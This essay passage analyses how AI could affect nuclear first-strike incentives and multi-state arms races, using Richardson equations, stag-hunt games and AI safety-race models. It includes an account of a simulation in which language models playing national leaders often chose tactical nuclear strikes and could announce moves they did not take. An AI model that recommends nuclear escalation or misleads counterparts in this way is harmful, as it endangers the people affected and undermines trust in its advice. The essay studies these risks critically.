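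The temptation to strike first can grow even though these numbers make a perfect strike look very unlikely. Suppose the attacker loses 6 points on the earlier scale for each surviving weapon. With 10 survivors, *F* is −60, and with 5 it is −30. Raising the success rate from 95 to 97.5 per cent therefore lowers the threshold for attack from 60 to 30 per cent, even though the chance of destroying every weapon remains below 1 per cent.

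The effect would be weaker if the first few weapons did most of the harm. A leader who thinks losing five cities is almost as bad as losing ten has little reason to strike first just to save five. Most governments probably think this way, which is the best reason to expect moderate improvements in counterforce to have moderate effects.

By the same numbers, a surprise attack in peacetime is very unattractive. Pimpale considers it the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But a government at peace has little reason to expect an attack. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, striking makes sense only when *F* is above −1, which at 6 points per surviving weapon requires a success rate of more than 99.9 per cent. In a crisis *q* is higher, but the success rate is lower because submarines have put to sea and launchers have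 left their garrisons. A government that expects to gain something beyond its own safety may still have reason to strike in peacetime.

The last column of the table matters most for the smaller nuclear-armed states. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would probably leave a large force able to retaliate, but it would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 20 targets. Fearon's argument assumes well-protected forces, and a state with few launchers may not have them. Adding launchers and shelters would protect such a state even if each one remained as easy to destroy, because the attacker would have to hit more targets. With 100 targets instead of 20, the chance of destroying them all would fall from 82 to 37 per cent.

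### Several rivals can discourage an attack and multiply the alarms

An attacker that disarms one rival has used up weapons and still faces the others. If that exposure subtracts 20 points, *F* falls from −30 to −50 and the threshold rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The presence of a third state can therefore cancel much of the temptation that AI adds.

Alliances strengthen this effect. pimpale notes that an attacker might have to disarm several allies at once, although it is unclear whether Britain and France would fight China after an attack on the United States. If a second arsenal also had 200 independent targets, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would have less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 400.

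This restraint weakens if conventional weapons can destroy nuclear launchers, and Johnson expects machine learning to help aircraft carrying such weapons penetrate air defences. An attacker would still have to consider the other nuclear-armed states, which might treat a conventional attack on one arsenal as preparation for an attack on theirs.

More rivals also mean more occasions for a false alarm, because there are more relationships in which an alarm could push the estimated chance of attack past the threshold. The chance of attack from each rival should be compared with the threshold separately rather than added to the others, since a strike on China would not stop an attack by Russia.

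Two rivals have two possible first strikes between them, one by each side. Three mutual rivals have six, and four have twelve. Suppose each strike has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of being launched because of a false alarm. The yearly risk is then about 0.2 per cent with two states, 0.6 per cent with three and 1.2 per cent with four. Three states would be as safe as two only if the caution induced by a third party cut the risk of each strike by two thirds, and nobody has the data to judge whether it does.

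The alarms may not be independent either. If the United States disperses its bombers because of a crisis with China, Russian sensors detect the movement too. Russia may raise its own alert level, and American and Chinese officials then have to decide whether Russia is protecting itself or preparing to take advantage of the crisis. AI that flags unusual activity would detect these changes sooner. The activity would be real, but the software might be no better than its users at telling which country the activity was aimed at.

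### Capability and belief

The values in the formula are a government's estimates, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the technology's actual state. He is writing about preventive attacks on a rival's AI development, such as sabotage of its data centres, but his point also applies to nuclear weapons. A leader may strike first after wrongly concluding that AI has located a rival's submarines, so an attack would probably succeed, or that the rival has located theirs, so an attack is probably coming.

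A state attacks pre-emptively when it thinks its rival is about to attack, and preventively when it thinks fighting now would be better than fighting later. The preventive motive lowers *P*, because peace today is worth less to a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy in five years. If *P* falls from 0 to −40, with *F* at −60 and *S* at −100, the threshold falls from 60 to 33 per cent, even though no state's current weapons have changed. If *F* were −30, the state would prefer to attack even if it saw no risk of being attacked.

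Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But he stresses that wars between states are rare, that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and that the most destructive wars are the easiest to deter because the harm they would bring is obvious. He therefore worries more about small or secret attacks, which seem likely to bring less harm but could escalate.

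American history somewhat supports his confidence. According to pimpale, the United States briefly had the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and many Americans thought it was close to having it again in the 1980s. A secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. If 99 per cent of the silos had been destroyed, 14 would have survived. The United States did not attack in either period. Two episodes involving the same potential attacker are limited evidence, but they suggest that even a favourable estimate of *F* is usually not enough to prompt a first strike.

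Fearon likewise doubts that better prospects of success would lead a government to calmly plan a first strike. He thinks it more likely that two governments in an intense crisis, or at the start of a war, would each fear that the other was about to strike, which is when the threshold matters most.

Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. Fearon points out that commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their computers cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work. If both sides worry about this, each has less reason to start a war. The effect would disappear if one side could find and remove the other's intrusions while its own remained in place.

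In their introduction to the collection, Michael Horowitz and his fellow editors call Fearon's argument a work of "strategic sobriety" but warn that belief in a new capability can be as destabilising as the capability itself. Mueller therefore advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate its military potential when a rival is insecure. He admits that the American government would struggle to follow this advice, because companies seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate and a larger voice in public debate.

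### Time pressure and the "flash war"

A shortage of time is dangerous because a government may have to decide whether to strike before it can check an alarm. Suppose an alarm raises *q* to 40 per cent, and ten more minutes of checking would either raise it to 90 per cent or lower it to 2 per cent. The government should usually check if it has ten minutes to spare, but otherwise it must decide while *q* is 40 per cent. It will still wait if its threshold for striking is 60 per cent, but it will strike if AI has helped lower that threshold to 30 per cent. Rushed decisions and better counterforce are therefore more dangerous together than either would be alone.

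Johnson illustrates the pressure with a fictional "flash war" between China and the United States, in which both governments rely on new AI advisers. At 6.30 one morning a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. False reports and cyberattacks follow, and China's mobile nuclear launchers begin to move. At 7.20 the American system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House approves an autonomous bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait.

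The Chinese system detects heavier American military communications and raises its estimate of the likelihood of a pre-emptive strike. At 7.45 it recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces in the Pacific, including those on Guam. Chinese leaders fear that the United States is about to disarm them, and approve the attack within five minutes. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions die in the exchange, and neither system's designers can explain its recommendations.

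In Johnson's story, each government takes a step that it could regard as defensive, which raises the other's estimate of *q*. The story makes this mechanism easy to follow, but it is not evidence that events would unfold this way, because Johnson chose every step and the ending. Some steps are doubtful, since leaders on both sides would have to accept drastic advice within minutes from systems they could not question. China's leaders would also have to misjudge *F* as well as *q*, because their attack would leave American missile submarines untouched and so do little to reduce the nuclear damage they feared.

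Only China and the United States exchange nuclear strikes in the story, but other states contribute to China's haste. Russia, Israel and Turkey have already fielded AI tools for drone swarms, and their success impresses China, which sacrifices rigorous testing to seek a first-mover advantage. Two of the three have nuclear weapons, but Johnson presents all three as examples China wants to follow, not as threats to its deterrent. The story therefore links China's haste to other states' progress in AI, but not to the number of nuclear rivals China has.

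### Nuclear crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, with a language model playing each leader. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

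On every turn the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more severe than the one chosen, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

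At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

The models behaved very differently in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing on the final turn and justified using nuclear weapons by saying the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". That is closer to a preventive motive than to fear of attack, because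 the deadline left it nothing to gain by waiting.

Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had more threatening plots. In one plot, the instructions stated that an enemy nuclear attack might be imminent and that whoever struck first would probably survive. These instructions gave the models a high *F* and a terrible *S* before play began. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one such game. In another game with the same instructions, Claude first pulled its forces back because it considered the intelligence uncertain, and went on to win.

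The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and the game ended once its advantage was large enough. A sufficiently heavy nuclear strike could therefore win before the victim had another turn to retaliate. Real nuclear deterrence depends on that retaliation, so the headline figures on the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons are weaker evidence about a first strike against a submarine force than they appear.

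Payne reports a "modest but consistent" advantage for the aggressor, which won 10 of the 18 games between different models, or 56 per cent. The sample is much too small to establish this. A fair coin would give 10 or more heads in 18 tosses about 41 per cent of the time, and the result is compatible with a true winning rate between about one third and three quarters. An experiment would need more than 600 games to have a good chance of detecting a true rate of 56 per cent.

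Running more games with the same design would not settle the question, because the aggressor was always the state with 1,944 nuclear warheads and the defender had 347. Any advantage could have come from the role or from the larger arsenal. Both sides also acted simultaneously, so the aggressor never moved first. A proper test would swap the arsenals between the roles, let one side strike before the other, and give the victim a chance to retaliate.

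The experiment is better evidence that an AI adviser's recommendations can change sharply with the description of the crisis. An adviser that seems restrained in open-ended exercises might recommend nuclear use once it has a deadline, and a government that had tested it only without deadlines would not know this. All the games had two sides, and Payne leaves crises with more parties to future work.

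## Arms-race models with more than two states

Premise 4 is that when one state deploys AI early, its rivals rush to deploy theirs. Theorists have modelled such responses for a century, mostly for two sides. But an arms race that would level off between any two states may never level off among four. Whether this matters for military AI depends on how strongly states react to one another and on whether analysts can count AI the way they count warheads.

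### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out, two countries have arms *x* and *y*, which change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

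In the first line, *k* is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the cost and fatigue of keeping its own arms slow its buildup, and *g* is a fixed grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second line uses separate rates for the rival.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with *k* = 0.4, *a* = 1 and *g* = 10. A country with an unarmed rival would settle at 10 units of arms, because at that level the drag equals the grievance. Each unit the rival has makes it want 0.4 units more. If both start from nothing, each increase provokes a smaller one, and they level off at about 17 units each. If *k* were larger than *a*, each increase would provoke a larger one and the race would never settle.

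Now let there be *n* identical states, each reacting to the arms of all the others. When they all hold the same amount *x*, each one's arms change by (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*. Setting this to zero gives the level at which the race can stop:

*x* = *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*)

This is a positive number only if *a* > (*n* − 1)*k*. Otherwise the reaction outweighs the drag at every level, and all the states keep arming. Unequal starting points don't change this, because the gap between any two states shrinks at the rate *a* + *k* regardless of whether total arms grow.

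| Number of states | Level each settles at | Total | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 33 | half the remaining distance closes in 1.2 years |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | half the remaining distance closes in 3.5 years |
| 4 | none | no limit | arms eventually double every 3.5 years |

All the states in this table are equally hostile, and their hostility stays constant as their number rises. Yet adding a third state triples what each of the others holds, and adding a fourth removes any limit on what they hold. Smith likewise notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. That happens here if *k* is 0.6, because *k* is less than 1 but 2*k* is greater than 1.

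In a race for combined parity, each state tries to match all its rivals together, so *k* equals *a*. Three states in such a race cannot meet the condition, which agrees with the earlier proof. Smith's example is Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined. If a state wants only a fixed number of surviving weapons for each rival, its *k* is zero.

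### What the result assumes

The result for *n* states depends mainly on every state reacting in full to every other, which nuclear-armed states do not do. If the five states in the chain from Pakistan through India, China and the United States to Russia each react only to their neighbours, at the same rates as before, the race settles at about 24 units for Pakistan and Russia, 35 for India and the United States, and 38 for China. At those rates, a race among five states that all reacted to one another would never settle. A chain of any length settles as long as *a* is at least 2*k*, so the number of rivals each state has matters much more than the number of states in the world.

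Richardson assumed that allies stop reacting to each other's arms, so alliances also reduce the number of reactions in his model. In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, Šiljak (1976) proved for a general version of the equations that forming alliances under this assumption cannot destabilise a stable race and is likely to lower everyone's arms. Alliances can also stabilise an unstable race. If the four states in the table form two pairs, each state reacts to only two rivals and settles at 50.

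Šiljak also noted that this argument does not account for countries outside an alliance, which may react to its members more strongly than before. If each of the four raised its *k* towards the opposing pair from 0.4 to 0.5, the race would again have no limit. Russia may well react this way to the alliance of Britain, France and the United States.

The equations also leave out choice. Richardson said they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A real government can notice that its rival is responding and decide to stop, and its budget limits how large its arsenal can grow. Even if a race settles at steady arms levels, a state may still have an incentive to strike first.

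### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory treats arming as a choice. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which two states decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a state that builds alone takes 2 from the other. If both build, each pays the cost and gains nothing. The same numbers can apply to two states deciding whether to field untested AI, with 1 as the expected harm from its failures. In each cell of the payoff table, state A's result comes first.

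| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A hurries** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A is better off by 1 if it hurries, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore hurry and end up at −1, although both would have preferred 0.

If a state gains only 0.5 from being ahead but still loses 2 from being behind, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. These payoffs could apply to two states that want to keep their deterrents and have no wish to conquer each other.

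| Stag hunt | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −0.5 |
| **A hurries** | −0.5, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each state now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or hurries. Both outcomes can last, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will.

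The difference matters for policy because reassurance works only in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would still rush even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so someone must change the payoffs, for example by punishing haste. Jervis (1978) adds in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that if the same states play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, it comes to resemble a stag hunt, since each would give up its freedom to arm if the others gave up theirs.

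Writers on AI disagree about which game applies. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because even the winner might lose control of its AI or end up in a war. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses both games. It presents a contest over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state would most like to accelerate while the rival accepts limits, and classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

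These choices follow from assumed payoffs that nobody has measured. The two tables show that a state is tempted to hurry against a restrained rival when the gain from being ahead exceeds the harm from the system's failures. That harm may be small for software that sorts surveillance images, which may make the prisoner's dilemma a plausible model. If the software could cause a mistaken nuclear launch, the harm is so large that few leads would be worth it. The two kinds of software may therefore need different game models, which adds to the earlier doubt about the step from premise 4 to premise 5.

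Analysts can also model the wrong game by leaving out an option. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis.

### A stag hunt with several states

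The number of states doesn't change the prediction in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state rushes to adopt military AI whatever the others do, but it can matter a great deal in a stag hunt. Suppose each state independently holds back with probability 0.9, and one state rushing is enough to end the others' restraint. The probability that restraint lasts is then 0.81 with two states and about 0.59 with five.

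| Number of states | Chance that all hold back | Chance, for one state, that all the others do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 9 | 39% | 43% |

The state in the stag-hunt table needs at least a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will hold back. The chance is above that threshold with up to three rivals but just below it with four, so adding a fifth state leads it to hurry, even though each rival is as trustworthy as before. The other states then have to lower their own estimates and may hurry too. For five states to have the same 81 per cent chance of all holding back as two states, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.96.

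The less secure a state is, the fewer rivals it takes to make it hurry. Jervis thought the main force behind the security dilemma was the harm a state suffers if it holds back while another does not. If being behind means a loss of 4 instead of 2, the state will hold back only if there is at least an 86 per cent chance that all its rivals will too, and it hurries once it has two rivals. Jervis's nuclear example is the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

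This game is the best support for the claim about multipolarity in simple game theory, because it combines the number of rivals with doubt about the deterrent. But it assumes that one state's haste harms all the others about equally, and France loses very little if India fields untested software. The probabilities are not independent either, since a public accident could make every government more careful at once, and a dramatic success could make them all less careful. The game also allows only two choices, whereas other models let each competitor decide how much safety to give up.

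### Jervis's two variables

The security dilemma does not require hostile intentions. Jervis points out that Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that the same navy could cut off any other country's trade and colonies. In his account, how much such measures frighten others depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

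| | Others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. | Arming causes some alarm, but all can still be fairly secure. |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but attack remains tempting. | Every protective measure looks like a threat, and waiting is dangerous. |

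Jervis judges whether attack or defence has the advantage in an arms race by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival adds to forces that could attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the race between two states settles. In Richardson's terms, this ratio is *k* divided by *a*. If the forces each state buys for protection could also attack, the ratio has to be below a half for three states that all threaten one another, and below a third for four. A moderate advantage for defence that would settle a race between two states may therefore be too small to settle one among several.

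Leaders can be wrong for years about whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attack to win quickly because it had done so in Bismarck's wars. Jervis thinks this belief explains why Richardson's theory fits the period so well, as states adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another's. Trenches and machine guns then showed that defence had been stronger.

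Second-strike capability on both sides has the same calming effect as a strong defence. AI is harder to place in the table. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images can also spot an invading army, so an observer who sees a state buy image-recognition software learns almost nothing about which use the state intends. Much of military AI therefore belongs in the right-hand column.

### Do real arsenals react to one another?

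Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable arms race. But exponential growth is weak evidence of a race because, as Smith explains, two countries' spending can grow in the same way if each has an arms industry that keeps asking for more, or if both are reacting to a third country.

Later researchers estimated the equations directly, by testing whether one country's arms help predict the next change in the other's. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of a stable relationship. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fitted the pattern better than most, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became openly nuclear-armed. This would be expected if nuclear weapons made matching a rival's arms less important, though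 a single case could have many other causes. The results also change with the measure of arms and the form of the equation, so a researcher who tries enough versions can usually find one that supports what they already believed.

The most relevant study for a three-power order, the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), is a historical review that does not use equations. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined the main nuclear decisions of the United States, Russia and China since the Cold War and found that most were not responses to the others' nuclear weapons.

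The American programme to replace missiles, submarines and bombers began because the old ones were wearing out. The United States did not copy Russia's nuclear torpedoes or other short-range nuclear weapons. Kroenig identifies two exceptions from 2018, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a proposed nuclear cruise missile, which were both responses to Russia. He argues that Russia started its modernisation before either of the other two states had begun to build up. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone may be exceptions, since they seem to be a reaction to American missile defences.

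China's nuclear expansion is the hardest case. Kroenig offers four explanations for it: fear of an American first strike, a new strategy of targeting enemy nuclear forces, a wish to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, and President Xi's ambition for a "world class" military. Only fear of a first strike would make the expansion a clear case of action and reaction. Kroenig doubts that explanation because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, two decades before the build-up, and because missile silos are easy to hit.

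Neither objection is decisive. A country may respond slowly if it lacks the money or technology at first, or if the threat grows gradually. Several hundred silos protect a force by their number, even though each is easy to hit. Kroenig also looks specifically for reactions to nuclear weapons, so a Chinese response to American missile defences or precise conventional missiles would hardly count, even though it would be a response to a rival's arms.

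His own forecast allows for a stronger reaction in future. American planners, he writes, have traditionally counted the targets in rival countries and assigned warheads to each, so every new Chinese silo requires more American warheads. He therefore expects the United States to need a larger arsenal, and recommends one even at the risk of a race. The finding that rivals seldom react makes this recommendation look less risky. The US Defense Department and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman help fund the programme that published the study, though the Atlantic Council says they are not responsible for its content. New START limited American deployments until February 2026, so the real test of his forecast began only then.

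The main rival explanation is domestic. Armed services want new equipment, manufacturers want orders, and leaders want prestige. Smith quotes the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought that armaments policy follows its own internal demands and that the idea of action and reaction was "at least highly dubious". Kroenig cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

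In Richardson's equations, the domestic explanation means a large *g* and a small *k*. If *k* is 0.1 instead of 0.4, even nine states that all react to one another reach a stable level of 50 units each. If *k* is zero, every state settles at 10, however many rivals it has. The evidence gives little reason to think that *k* is high enough for one more nuclear power to turn a stable competition into an endless one, though it does not show that *k* is zero.

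### What would count as a stock of AI?

Applying these models to machine learning requires deciding what *x* represents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a pair of Richardson-type equations to model a contest between AI attackers and defenders, with a boundary between containment and runaway growth. It treats capability as a stock that accumulates. This is legitimate in theory, but there is no agreed unit of military AI capability.

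Different measures of military AI give different results. Spending is an input, and a constant budget buys more capability as algorithms become more efficient. A count of drones leaves out the quality of their software, and a count of computer chips leaves out what they are running. Without an agreed measure of the stock, no one can estimate *k* or establish whether it is smaller than *a*, and researchers have even more freedom to choose a convenient measure than they had with military budgets.

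Expense eventually slows an arms race in Richardson's model, but it may do little to slow a race in military AI. AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, according to Paul Scharre in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whose argument Smith summarises, thought that Richardson's model did not fit technologies with increasing returns to scale. Software is probably one of these, because the first copy is expensive and later ones are nearly free. A race in such a technology can settle at either a low or a high level of arms, and an agreement might move states from the high level to the low one. Increasing returns also help the leader stay ahead, which gives weaker states a reason to invest in something else.

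Under secrecy, states react to estimates of how much AI their rivals have. If each of three states thinks its rivals have 50 per cent more than they do, the effective *k* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and a race that would have settled at 50 no longer settles. If each state misses half of what its rivals have, *k* falls to 0.2 and the race settles at 17. Under complete secrecy, a government may assume a fixed threat from each rival. Nothing a rival does changes that assumption, so there is no spiral. But rivals don't reward restraint either, so in a stag hunt there is much less reason to expect it.

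States may also be late to discover a rival's software. In the simple equations, a delay in noticing a rival's arms slows the race but doesn't affect whether it settles. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) studies a more general version and finds that steady arms levels can give way to repeated cycles when the delay passes a critical length. One outcome it describes is a "chronic arms race" that becomes a permanent background to the two countries' relations.

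The overlap between civilian and military AI raises *g*, because companies improve the technology for their customers regardless of what rival armies do. It also makes governments more likely to count civilian systems as military ones. With the rates used earlier, if each state mistakes 10 units of civilian AI in every rival country for weapons, two states settle at 23 instead of 17, but three settle at 90 instead of 50. The increase is larger with three states because each reacts to the overreactions of two rivals. The collection by Kreps and colleagues proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications, partly because its contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

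One state's published research adds directly to its rivals' abilities, which its warheads never do. If American researchers publish a better method and Chinese systems improve the following year, a statistical test would find a positive *k*, as if China had reacted to a threat, even if nobody there had felt threatened. Openness also makes a lead shorter and less valuable. That can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided that being behind for a short time would still do more harm than the software's failures.

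The factor (*n* − 1) is doubtful for software. Warheads get used up, so a planner has reason to add rival arsenals together. But a program that recognises missile launchers works against any number of countries, and a state that has matched its most advanced rival has matched them all. If states react only to the most advanced rival, the condition for settling is *a* > *k* for any number of states, and with the earlier rates every state stops at 17. The drones and missiles that carry the software do get used up, so the rivals' combined total still matters for them.

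More rivals would still add some pressure, because they make it more likely that one of them is far ahead. If each rival's progress is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the leading rival's progress averages 50 with one rival, 67 with two and 80 with four. Each additional rival raises that average by less than the one before.

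## Models in which competitors trade safety for speed

Richardson's equations and the security dilemma cover the danger a state faces from its rivals' weapons, but a state that skips tests to field AI sooner is also in danger from its own AI. In a newer group of models, each competitor decides how much safety to give up, and one competitor's failure can harm all of them. These models are the closest formal match for premises 3 and 4, that insecure states accept less tested AI and that their rivals then hurry too. Most of the models describe a race to AGI or superintelligence. Nobody has measured the quantities in them, so they can show which conditions would lead states to rush but not how much any real government is rushing.

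### Racing to the precipice

Most later work builds on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
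4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much of a gap in ability a team can make up by dropping precautions. When *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap. When *µ* is 5, it makes up for only a fifth of that gap.

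Suppose *µ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Two teams at complete safety each have an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 10 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by about 0.05. But the half of contests it would have won anyway now carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.05. The cut isn't worth making, and both teams stay at complete safety.

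With three teams, the same cut still gains about 0.05 but costs only 0.033, because each team would otherwise have won just one time in three. All three therefore reduce their precautions until *s* is two thirds, and the risk of disaster is one third. In general, as long as nobody knows anyone's capability,

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1.

The formula multiplies the number of competitors (*n*) by their enmity (*e*), so doubling either has the same effect. This matters for the claim about multipolarity because a state that trusts its second-strike capability has less to fear from a rival's lead in AI, which means a lower *e*. If *e* were 0.25 instead of 0.5, three teams would keep all their precautions. But *n* is the number of competitors for the technology, who may not be nuclear rivals.

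Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other. If enmities differ, the *e* in the formula becomes a team's average enmity towards the rest. In the example, four equally hostile teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, which falls to 25 per cent if they form two friendly pairs. As in Richardson's model, a competitor adds less danger if it is allied with some of the others.

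The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the same *µ* and *e* as before.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks with safety because it will probably lose if it is careful. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so if *e* is 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking even greater risks to overtake it.

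Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but that either private or public knowledge can be the more dangerous of the other two cases. If *µ* is 3 and *e* is 1, two teams run a 15 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 30 per cent risk when both capabilities are public. Adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public. It can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skimping on safety gives little advantage, because a weak and careless team is unlikely to beat many others. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk in the private case falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

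Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Armed forces buying image-recognition software know much more about their own systems than about their rivals', so the middle column of the table comes closest to describing them. In that column, two competitors already run a 56 per cent risk, and a third adds only 7 percentage points, compared with 33 when competitors don't know even their own capability. If this column describes military AI best, most of the lost safety comes from having a rival at all, and adding more rivals makes little difference.

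### Luck, waiting and the state that is behind

The highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny shortcut can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and one whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

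The risk of disaster usually rises with decisiveness (*m*), because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. Two states compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, but both may cut corners when they discover they are level. In an example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. At lower values, level rivals have less reason to cut corners because doing so adds little to their chance of winning.

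Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It increased its spending enormously and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to greater decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which explains the haste at least as well.

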